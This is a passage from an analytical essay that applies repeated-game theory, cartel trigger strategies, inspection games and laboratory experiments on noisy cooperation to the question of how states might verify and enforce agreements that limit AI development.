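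### When the accused believes it is innocent

An execution error occurs when a party defects unintentionally and both sides can see that it did. For example, an engineer in B might restart a training run without carrying over the count of operations, so that the run exceeds the limit, and B's government might report it. A perception error occurs when B complies but A believes it defected, as when A mistakes a busy inference cluster for a training run. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, both errors lead to the same cycle of retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat, a rule meant to end that cycle, works only for execution errors.

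Under the contrite rule, each player keeps track of both players' standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects loses that standing unless the defection was a deserved punishment, meaning that the player was in good standing and the opponent was not. A contrite player defects when punishment is deserved and otherwise cooperates.

Suppose A defects by accident in round 2. A knows it is at fault, so in round 3 it cooperates and accepts B's retaliation. B keeps its good standing because it was entitled to retaliate, and A regains its good standing by cooperating. From round 4, both cooperate. Each side scores 5 over rounds 2 and 3, 1 point less than it would have scored without the accident.

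Suppose A misreads B's cooperation in round 1 as defection. A defects in round 2 as punishment. B knows that it cooperated, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 3. A believes the matter was settled when B cooperated in round 2, so it treats the retaliation as a new offence. In the table, A's move comes first, and C and D stand for cooperation and defection.

| Rule and error | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
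|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, either error | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite tit-for-tat, execution error by A in round 2 | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat, perception error by A in round 1 | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |

The moves in the two contrite games are identical for three rounds, so an outsider who saw only those moves could not tell which error had occurred. The games diverge in round 4 because the players hold different beliefs about who defected first. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that after the perception error the players average (T + S)/2, or 2.5 points, the same as under ordinary tit-for-tat.

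The good results for contrition apply only partly to AI, because they come from simulations in which players sometimes made the wrong move but never misread one. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found generosity effective when the other players had not adapted to noise and contrition effective when they had. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 evolutionary simulations that started from constant defectors, with T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, raised to 5.5. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of them. A false alarm from a power meter or satellite image is a misreading, and a government that has broken no rule has nothing to be contrite about. It might still defuse the quarrel if it learned what its rival had seen and could explain it, but the players in these models cannot exchange evidence.

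### Switching after a bad result

Generosity works for both kinds of error because the forgiving player does not need to know who was at fault. The same is true of win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), in which a player repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0.

If A misreads B's cooperation in round 1, A believes that it scored 0, so it switches to defection. In round 2 A scores 5 and keeps defecting, while B scores 0 and switches to defection. In round 3 both score 1 and switch again, so they are cooperating by round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3 A collects 6 points, the same as it would have without the misreading, and B collects 1. B made no mistake, but it bears the whole 5-point loss and must still return to cooperation.

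In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported that this rule, also called Pavlov, did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations where new strategies kept appearing. But it has a serious weakness against a rival who always defects. Pavlov scores 0, switches to defection, scores 1, switches back and scores 0 again. It averages half a point per round, while the defector averages 3, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation. Wu and Axelrod concluded that the rule is not robust, and Boerlijst and colleagues show that with these payoffs a population of Pavlov players is not stable against invaders.

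Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, whose players cooperate again only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error, and constant defectors can exploit it only every third round, for an average payoff of 2.33. It is stable at these payoffs if the chance of another round is above about 62%. Its fixed punishment period resembles the rules economists have worked out for retaliating after a noisy signal.

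These recoveries assume that both sides move at the same time, but AI rivals would more often respond to each other in turn. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay, lose-shift corrects errors when players take turns. A rule called Forgiver corrects them within three rounds by retaliating once and then offering cooperation again, even if the rival is still defecting. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when players take turns and errors are possible, every stable cooperative rule that depends only on the previous round must include some randomness. A government that wanted a simple, predictable policy would therefore have to base it on more than the previous round.

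### Tournaments with noise

Tit-for-tat loses its lead under noise in simulations with many competing rules, but the results differ on what should replace it. In a 1991 computer tournament in which noise interfered with monitoring partners, tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective programs were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Knight and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they replayed Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each move. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and programs that cooperated less than their partners tended to score better. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat.

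The difference probably lies in the opponents. The people who wrote the programs for Axelrod's tournaments expected a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues point out that many would have added a way to forgive if they had expected noise. Programs that cannot stop retaliating are poor partners for a generous player. The tournaments also reward the best average score against dozens of opponents, whereas a state in a two-sided agreement has one rival and cares most about the outcome with that rival.

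Some of the programs that coped better with noise used more than the last move. The runner-up in the 25,000 repeated tournaments, a program by Otto Borufsen, normally plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to break out of alternating retaliation. It reviews the opponent's record every 25 moves and starts to defect only if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile. It finished ahead of tit-for-tat in the noisy replay. In a 2005 competition with noise, the best program that did not rely on colluding programs built a model of its opponent and used breaks in regular behaviour to distinguish errors from real changes of policy. Both methods need an opponent with a long and fairly regular record.

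### How far the models carry over to AI

An AI agreement might never produce such a record. If the parties reviewed compliance once a year, 25 moves would take 25 years. A short game also weakens deterrence. Let w be the probability of another round. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points now and expects to lose 3w in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters the defection only if w is at least two thirds. The limit of one third on forgiveness assumes the game continues indefinitely. If w is 0.9, which means ten rounds on average, the limit is about a quarter even without misreading.

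Moves in AI are also slow and hard to reverse. In the game, players who return to cooperation are back where they began. A state that wrongly retaliates by training a larger model still has that model after it resumes restraint, and its rival may insist on catching up before doing the same. The two rounds of mutual defection that return Prudent Pavlov players to cooperation could leave both states with the capabilities the agreement was supposed to prevent.

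The payoffs would also change. If the reward for defecting alone rose from 5 to 5.5, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up AI research, the safe level of forgiveness would fall from a third to a sixth. If the reward rose to 6, the safe level would be zero. Neither side knows its own payoffs this precisely, let alone its rival's, so a state could not calculate how much forgiveness is safe.

A decisive lead would weaken the argument for tit-for-tat the most, because the rule deters defection only through retaliation in the next round. Suppose a single defection has probability d of putting the defector so far ahead that retaliation no longer hurts it, and it keeps scoring at least 3 points a round. On average, the defector then loses at most 3 × (1 − d) points to retaliation. If d is above one third, this is less than the 2 points it gains by defecting, even if its rival detects every violation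 and never raises a false alarm.

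## How strict a trigger should be and how long retaliation should last

A tit-for-tat player answers every apparent defection with a single defection. The parties to a written agreement could instead wait for stronger evidence before responding, and they could retaliate for two reviews or for twenty. Economists worked out how these two choices depend on each other by studying cartels, whose members also promise restraint without being able to watch one another.

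### Price wars that nobody provoked

Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that the price stays high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. When the price is low, a firm may have overproduced, or customers may have bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before limiting production again.

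If the firms choose the trigger price and the length of the price war well, none of them cheats, because the added risk of a price war outweighs the gain from selling more. But weak demand still sets off price wars. Each firm then knows that the others complied, since none of them had a reason to cheat. They start the price war anyway because, if they ignored a low price, firms would stop expecting low prices to trigger price wars, and overproduction would become profitable. A single firm also gains nothing by holding back output during a price war while its rivals compete.

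Green and Porter give an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail-freight cartel of the 1880s. In a normal week, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. That makes about one price war a year, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though they have all kept the agreement.

An AI agreement could put governments in the same position. A might be almost sure that B's 10-megawatt building is innocent and still have to suspend its restraint, because B would otherwise learn that such buildings bring no response. Both sides would gain by overlooking this one alarm, but if each expects the other to agree to that, the threat no longer deters either side.

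### The simplest version of the model

Suppose each side earns 1 in a period when both comply and 0 in a period of retaliation. A side that cheats on a complying rival earns an extra g. Both sides see a bad signal with probability p if both complied and q if one of them cheated. The signal starts T periods of retaliation, after which both comply again. A payoff one period away is worth d times as much as the same payoff today.

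Let V be the average value of the agreement to a side that complies, on a scale where unbroken compliance is worth 1. The current period contributes 1 − d to that average. The next period starts with the agreement intact with probability 1 − p. With probability p it starts with retaliation, and the agreement's value returns only after T periods. So

V = (1 − d) + d × [(1 − p) × V + p × dᵀ × V],

which gives

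V = (1 − d) / (1 − d + d × p × (1 − dᵀ)).

Cheating once adds g today, worth (1 − d) × g on this scale, and raises the probability of retaliation from p to q. Retaliation costs (1 − dᵀ) × V, because it postpones the rest of the agreement by T periods. Cheating therefore does not pay if

(1 − d) × g ≤ d × (q − p) × (1 − dᵀ) × V.

The table uses d = 0.95, g = 0.5 and p = 0.1.

| Chance of a bad signal after cheating (q) | Length of retaliation | Value of the agreement (V) | Does it deter cheating? |
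|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 period | 0.91 | No |
| 60% | 2 periods | 0.84 | Yes |
| 60% | Permanent | 0.34 | Yes |
| 20% | 2 periods | 0.84 | No |
| 20% | 14 periods | 0.51 | No |
| 20% | 15 periods | 0.50 | Yes |

Better signals permit milder retaliation. With the better signal, two periods of retaliation are enough, and the parties keep 84% of the value of unbroken compliance. Permanent retaliation would also deter cheating, but it leaves them only 34%, because a false alarm eventually ends the agreement for good. With the poorer signal, they need 15 periods and keep about half. Innocent conduct sets off both signals equally often, but the poorer one responds so weakly to cheating that deterrence requires a long punishment.

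If the parties could set the length of retaliation exactly, instead of in whole periods, the best they could achieve would be

V = 1 − g / (q/p − 1).

An alarm multiplies the odds that a party has cheated by q/p. The parties lose 10% of the agreement's value when this ratio is 6, and 50% when it is 2. The loss does not depend on the discount factor, so more patience does not reduce it, though patience does affect whether deterrence is possible at all. With the table's values of d, g and p, no length of retaliation deters cheating if q is below about 18%.

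False alarms are the only reason to keep retaliation short. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies a similar trigger arrangement to AI governance but assumes that false alarms never happen, so p is zero and V is 1 however long retaliation lasts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, permanent punishment would reduce V to 0.84. People may still choose it. In a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones.

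### How much evidence to wait for

The same formulas show which alarm threshold works best. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, has g = 1. For each of the three invented thresholds, the next table gives the shortest retaliation that deters cheating in this game, again with d = 0.95. In this example, both sides see the same alarm and retaliate together.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms (p) | Detection (q) | Retaliation needed | V | Average payoff in points |
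|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 98% | 3 periods | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| Middle | 10% | 90% | 2 periods | 0.84 | 2.69 |
| High | 1% | 60% | 2 periods | 0.98 | 2.96 |

With the high threshold, a deliberate defection was profitable against tit-for-tat. A second period of retaliation removes that profit with almost no loss, because innocent players so rarely go through it. The economist David Pearce gave the general reason in a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Responding to more kinds of signal with a milder punishment usually loses value, because the wider set of signals is less reliable for telling good conduct from bad.

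With these payoffs, however, a threshold so high that it catches only 5% of violations deters nobody, even if retaliation never ends. The parties can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times, because it then needs fewer and shorter price wars. The AI equivalent would be a somewhat looser limit on training, which leaves less to gain by exceeding it. Halving g halves the loss in the formula above.

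Waiting also lets the parties combine evidence. Suppose they hold ten reviews, each with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 60% detection rate, and respond only if at least four raise an alarm. If errors are independent, a compliant rival faces a response 1.3% of the time, and one that cheats throughout faces a response 95% of the time. But a rival that cheats during just one of the ten reviews raises its risk only from 1.3% to 3.5%, so deterring such brief cheating would take much longer retaliation.

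*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trade-off. Its players test each other's conduct statistically and retaliate permanently once the evidence is strong enough. One version updates the test after every round and caps the probability of punishing an innocent player, however long the game lasts, but it works only against a rival whose way of cheating stays the same from round to round. The other version tests separate blocks of rounds and works against any pattern of cheating, but it does not cap false punishments over the whole game. The first version would not cover a state that hid one large training run between years of compliance, because that state's conduct would change over time.

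### When each side has its own evidence

Cartel members all see the same price, but rival states would often rely on their own satellites and informants, so B might never learn what A had seen. Economists call this private monitoring, and it undermines the reasoning behind the price wars.

Suppose an agreement deters cheating, and A receives an alarm. A should conclude that the alarm is false, because B had no reason to cheat. If the alarm is public, A retaliates anyway because it expects B to do the same. If the alarm is private, A expects B to keep complying and can preserve the agreement by ignoring the alarm. But if A ignores every alarm, B has a reason to cheat.

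*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) models firms that cannot see their rivals' secret price cuts but get a rough indication of them from their own sales. The paper constructs equilibria in which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they have observed, and proves that communication makes a wide range of cooperative outcomes possible for patient players. Olivier Compte published a similar analysis the same year. In both models, the players report their private signals publicly and at the same time (Aoyagi, 2005).

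The reports turn private evidence into a shared signal, so both sides know when retaliation starts, why, and when it will end. Announcing an alarm before acting on it could also stop the cycle that a perception error starts in tit-for-tat, because B could recognise A's retaliation as punishment and wait for it to end. But the reports must be honest, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could invent an alarm, while one that was profiting from the agreement could hide a real one. Honesty is easiest to secure when a party's report does not change its own payoff.

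A report can also reveal more to a rival than the sender intended. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, so a competitor may speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, the competitor accelerates after 61% of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel that reaches only defenders reduces this to 8%. The model is about hazards rather than accusations of cheating, but a state that revealed how it had detected a violation would face a similar risk.

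### Inspecting at random

In the models so far, monitoring is free and continuous. If it is expensive, each side must also decide when to monitor. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) show that patient players can sustain cooperation however much observation costs, but in their main case a player who pays to observe sees the rival's action accurately, which may not be true of a data centre inspection.

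Inspection games model this choice. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed one for arms control in 1962, in which the inspector had fewer inspections than the other side had chances to cheat. In the simplest case, A decides once whether to inspect and B decides once whether to cheat. Suppose B gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 if A's inspection finds it. B would never cheat if A always inspected, so A would be wasting its money, but B would always cheat if A never inspected. In equilibrium, A therefore inspects at random and B cheats at random.

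A inspects just often enough to make B indifferent between cheating and complying. If B gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 3 when caught, the probability of an inspection, s, satisfies (1 − s) × 1 = s × 3, so A inspects 25% of the time. B cheats just often enough to make A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If an inspection lowers A's payoff by 1 and finding a violation raises it by 10, B cheats 10% of the time.

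Raising B's loss from 3 to 7 halves A's inspections to 12.5%, but B still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on A's payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the auditing of AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also reports that in laboratory experiments, heavier penalties reduced inspections, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. To reduce cheating in the model, A has to lower the cost of inspecting. Halving it halves B's cheating rate to 5%.

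In 1989 Donald Wittman extended the analysis of arms control verification to imperfect detection. If each inspection in the example finds 80% of violations, A has to inspect 31% of the time and B cheats 12.5% of the time. Limited coverage weakens detection further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of 20 items and finds 80% of the faults in the items they check. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The same arithmetic would apply to inspectors who could visit 8 of a country's 20 data centres each year, if the violation stayed at one site and the inspectors chose sites at random.

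### From arms races to AI races

In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), George Downs and David Rocke studied this kind of uncertainty in arms races, where states try to influence each other's weapons building through their actions rather than through talks, with imperfect intelligence about what the other side is doing. *IAEA Solution* (2022) counts their work among the repeated-game models and objects that such models leave out stocks of weapons and knowledge, which carry over from one period to the next.

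The simple model shows how much this omission could matter. With the 60% signal and two periods of retaliation, the agreement was worth 0.84. Suppose that each bout of retaliation also permanently reduces the value of everything that follows by 20%, because both sides keep the more capable AI systems they built in the meantime. The agreement is then worth 0.65. The lasting damage adds to the deterrent, so one period of retaliation is now enough to deter violations, but shortening it raises the value only to 0.69. The parties cannot undo the lasting damage after they discover that the alarm was false.

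Several recent models of AI competition leave out the problem of observation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that two states would each prefer to pause if they considered losing control of AI bad enough. In their model, the states choose once and neither monitors the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also use a one-shot game, in which both countries have the same information. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, so verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. These models help explain why states might want an agreement, but a government deciding how to respond to an alarm would need a model in which the alarm could be wrong.

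Better information does not always make a race safer. In the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states can trade safety for speed, and revealing their capabilities to each other can raise or lower the risk, depending on how far apart they turn out to be. The related paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* explains that a state that finds itself far behind may give up, which lowers the risk, while one that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed, which raises it.

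*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each choose when to stop racing. In one version, a firm sees immediately that its rival has stopped. In the other, it finds out only after a random delay, and even then it does not learn when the rival stopped. During the delay, a firm that has stopped looks to its rival as if it were still racing, which has the same effect as a false alarm. If the average delay were two months, for example, there would be a 22% chance that the rival still had not noticed after three months.

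*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers monitoring in the most detail. In its model, two countries pause AI development, and each can secretly resume. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 from an open race. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of discovery reaches 32% (0.7/2.2). At that level, 68% of secret advances would still succeed, so deterrence depends on the rival weighing the payoffs in the same way and deciding not to try.

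The time available for discovery shrinks as the pause goes on. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years only 5.7. Gan notes that Avenhaus and Canty studied the timeliness of inspections in 1996, and adds a link between timeliness and cost. As the available time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative figures, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement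 at the original cost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar case for verification in near-real time, which would leave a defector only hours to build a lead.

Gan assumes that every finding is true, and says that false findings and private monitoring would need a richer model. A rough extension suggests that false findings would shorten the agreement. Suppose that in 10% of review periods a false finding sends both countries back to racing, whatever they have done. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35, so the countries will pay for less monitoring, and the agreement lasts until about month 16 instead of month 18.9. If this happens in 30% of review periods, the agreement lasts only until about month 7.

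## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with errors

Models such as Green and Porter's show how parties should respond to a signal that may be wrong, provided that each calculates correctly and expects the other to do the same. Economists have also studied how people actually respond, by having volunteers play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money while a computer reverses some of their moves, or some of the moves they see. The volunteers often cooperate where theory predicts little or no cooperation, and many don't punish a first apparent defection. Some are this lenient even when the signal is too unreliable for leniency to be safe.

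### Letting the first defection pass

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard. In each round, a player could cooperate by giving up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, or defect by keeping the 2 points. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so games averaged about eight rounds. Most people played around ten games, each with a new partner.

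In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. These were execution errors, since both players saw the resulting defection but only the player who made it knew it was unintended. The table gives results from each person's last four games. Leniency is the share of players who kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness is the share who returned to cooperation after retaliating.

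| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12.5% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 points | 12.5% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 points | 12.5% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 points | 12.5% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 points | 6.25% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 points | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

With a benefit of 3, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but people cooperated about a third of the time. With a benefit of 4 or 5, cooperation is an equilibrium only if players look back more than one round, and many did.

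An error rate of 6.25% did not reduce cooperation. Two strict tit-for-tat players would eventually lose half their cooperation at that rate, but the participants had adapted. In a questionnaire, many said they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. At an error rate of 12.5%, leniency no longer kept cooperation at its former level.

People who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more lenient than others, which suggests that leniency was strategic rather than kind. That makes the result somewhat more relevant to governments. Camerer and colleagues repeated the study in 2016, and FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful.

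### Inferring strategies from choices

Experimenters see only players' choices, and different strategies can produce the same choices. If two players cooperate in every round, nobody learns how either would have responded to a defection. Random errors help by creating defections for players to respond to.

Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 strategies, some from earlier theory and some from players' descriptions of what they had done. They assumed that each person kept to one strategy throughout the last four games, apart from occasional slips, and calculated how likely that person's choices would be under each strategy.

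Suppose a player cooperates, sees the partner defect, cooperates again, sees a second defection and then defects. Tit-for-two-tats predicts all three choices. Tit-for-tat predicts only the first and third, so the second would have to be a slip. At a slip rate of 9%, roughly the rate estimated from the data for a benefit of 8, the choices are about ten times as probable under tit-for-two-tats (0.91/0.09). The last step is to find the mixture of strategies that makes the whole group's choices most probable. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players with known strategies, it recovered the mixture well, though it may miss strategies that fewer than 5% of people use.

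With a benefit of 8 and the higher error rate, an estimated 63% of people used lenient strategies, including 20% who played tit-for-two-tats, the most common of them. Only 7% played ordinary tit-for-tat, and 23% always defected. The estimated share playing win-stay, lose-shift was zero, although that strategy is an equilibrium at these payoffs.

### What leniency earned

Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mixture of opponents that people actually faced.

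| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 29.7 |
| Permanent retaliation after three bad rounds in a row | 1.8 | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 28.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 25.4 |
| Permanent retaliation after one defection | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 21.0 |

With a benefit of 8, tit-for-two-tats earned only 2% more than tit-for-tat. A strict trigger therefore lowered earnings only slightly when retaliation was short, and permanent retaliation lowered them only slightly when it took three bad rounds in a row to start it. Combining a strict trigger with permanent retaliation lowered earnings by 19%. In longer games, permanent retaliation with the lenient trigger would do worse, because three bad rounds in a row would eventually occur by accident.

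With a benefit of 3, the order is almost reversed. Many opponents defected whatever happened, so a player who let a defection pass was usually helping someone who would not cooperate in return.

Leniency could also be exploited when benefits were higher. A player who defected in the first round and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, by 0.2% with a benefit of 8 and 0.9% with a benefit of 5. With a benefit of 4, a similar strategy would have gained about 5%, but hardly anyone tried it. A government that had studied one lenient rival for years would be more likely to notice the opportunity than a student facing a series of strangers.

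Many of those who always defected would have done better by cooperating, but had little chance to find out. Sixteen percent of people defected in more than 85% of their rounds when the benefit was 8. They almost never tested how a partner would respond to cooperation, and random errors made their evidence harder to interpret. Two states that each began by expecting the other to cheat could likewise keep defecting without learning whether cooperation would be better for them.

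### Showing or announcing the intended move

Players in the 2012 study had to guess whether a defection was deliberate. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, showed players both the move the partner had chosen and the move the computer carried out. The comparison covers 338 people, including groups from the earlier study, with the same one-in-eight error rate and benefits of 3 and 8.

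With a benefit of 3, cooperation rose from 32% to 60%. With a benefit of 8, it rose from 59% to 75%, close to the 78% that people reached without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players based their next move on the intention 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies, because they no longer needed a long record to work out what the partner had meant to do.

With a benefit of 3, about 15% of players counted defections against their partners even with proof that they were accidental. The way an accident is described may also affect how people judge it. In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the same random process either as an error in carrying out a choice or as a lottery. People rated a bad outcome as less intentional when they read about an error (2.3 on a seven-point scale) than when they read about a lottery (3.3).

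In the experiment, the computer reported the intended move, and nobody could forge or dispute the report. The nearest equivalent for an AI agreement would be a record showing that a training run exceeded the limit because an engineer lost count of the operations. After a false alarm, a government that never broke the limit would need the record to prove what it did as well as what it intended.

If B has no such record, it can only give its word. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players could announce their intended moves in a repeated game with execution errors. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally.

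Arechar and colleagues found that the messages increased cooperation when a player paid 2 points to give the partner 4, but reduced it when the partner received only 3. They conclude that cheap talk can promote cooperation only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate. People evidently gave the messages some weight, since cooperation changed, but a promise from a rival with little to gain from an agreement may be worse than no promise.

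### When only one side sees the alarm

In these experiments both players saw the same final moves, whereas under private monitoring each side has only its own evidence. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared three versions of one game that differed only in what players could see. The figures here come from the 2015 working paper by Aoyagi and colleagues, which covers 206 people at New York University.

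Mutual cooperation earned each player about 42 points on average, and mutual defection about 20. When only one player defected, the defector earned about 50 and the other player about 12. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. In the two versions with errors, players received a wrong signal about their partner's move 10% of the time, so these were perception errors.

| What a player saw | Cooperation in the last four games | Cooperated again after one bad signal | Estimated share of lenient strategies |
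|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real move | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| A noisy signal that both players saw | 58% | 55% | 48% |
| A noisy signal that only one player saw | 46% | 47% | 51% |

The theory of private monitoring suggests that cooperation should be hardest in the last version, but people cooperated there as often as they did with perfect information. The gap between the two noisy versions was not statistically significant.

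One possible explanation is that players had good reason to take private alarms seriously. The theoretical difficulty arises when A ignores an alarm because A is sure that B has no reason to cheat. In the private version, however, an estimated 27% of people always defected. If everyone else cooperated, a bad signal in the first round would raise the chance of facing someone who always defects from 27% to 77%. After two good signals followed by a bad one, that chance would be only 4%.

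In the private version, about 20% of people used the most common cooperative strategy, which follows the same logic. The player keeps a score that starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal, falls by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the score is zero or higher. A player who has seen two good signals therefore keeps cooperating after a bad one, which would have led to defection in the first round. An inspectorate could use a similar score in place of random forgiveness.

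Learning the truth afterwards may also help cooperation. The players at New York University saw the full record of moves and signals after every game. Aoyagi and colleagues also cite a 2002 experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, in which the experimenters occasionally falsified the payoffs shown to people. People cooperated less when the experimenters did not reveal the false figures later. A state that discovers its alarm was false therefore has some reason to tell its rival, even if the dispute is over.

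### Weak responses to weak evidence

When signals are poor, deterring cheating takes a larger response. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested whether people respond this way. Their 224 participants in Tokyo saw private signals that were correct either 90% or 70% of the time. Each player earned 60 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 70 and the other player earned 5. Games had a 29 in 30 chance of continuing after each round.

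A player who cooperates gives up 10 points, whatever the partner does. In return, the partner is more likely to see a good signal, by 80 percentage points with the accurate signal (90% instead of 10%) and by 40 with the poor one (70% instead of 30%). A partner's cooperation is worth 55 points. Let r be the difference between how often the partner cooperates after a good signal and after a bad one. If the partner responds only to the latest signal, cooperation pays for itself when

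(29/30) × (increase in the chance of a good signal) × r × 55 ≥ 10.

| Accuracy of the signal | Cooperation | r needed | r observed | Points regained by giving up 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 15.5 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 6.1 |

With the accurate signal, people retaliated more than they needed to. With the poor signal, they retaliated so little that a partner could have gained by always defecting. In a repeated game, reluctance to punish on weak evidence removes the deterrent when detection is already poor, though the same reluctance is reasonable in a court, where the aim is to avoid convicting the innocent. People still cooperated in 60% of rounds with the poor signal. Many therefore either did not notice that they could gain by defecting or chose not to do so.

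Kayaba and colleagues also disagree with the 2012 study about what leniency is. They added many strategies with random responses to the list of candidates, and estimated that 60–80% of their participants played some form of generous tit-for-tat. On this account, people who let a bad signal pass are responding to each signal with a certain probability, rather than waiting for a second one. Fudenberg and colleagues had tried a few random strategies and still attributed most leniency to longer memory. A rival could count on getting away with one isolated violation against someone who waits for a second alarm, but not against someone who responds at random.

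Experimenters can choose one side's strategy themselves instead of inferring it. Rand and colleagues describe a 2002 psychology experiment by Van Lange and colleagues in which people could vary how much they cooperated and random errors changed the outcome. The experimenters told participants that their partner was a person, but it was a computer playing either tit-for-tat or the more generous tit-for-two-tats. This design isolates the effect of a partner's generosity, which is hard to do when two people adapt to each other.

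### What carries over poorly to states

Cooperating in the Harvard study cost about 7 cents a round. Participants earned $22 on average for the whole session and took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision. A player who wrongly gave a partner the benefit of the doubt lost a few cents, and both players started the next game even. A rival's lead in AI, by contrast, would remain after a dispute over commitments ended.

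The players also knew the error rate from the instructions. Suppose a player initially sees a 20% chance that the partner always defects, and otherwise expects the partner to cooperate. If errors affect one move in eight, a first defection raises that chance to 64%. If the player believed that errors affected only one move in a hundred, the same defection would raise it to 96%, and leniency would seem unwise. For AI, the error rate is uncertain, as with the power-meter detector, and a state that assumed too low a rate would be too quick to accuse.

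The participants also had more practice than governments would. The results above come mostly from the later games of each session, after people had played with several partners and seen how their strategies worked. Two governments would have one agreement with each other, and an early mistake might end it before either had learned anything.

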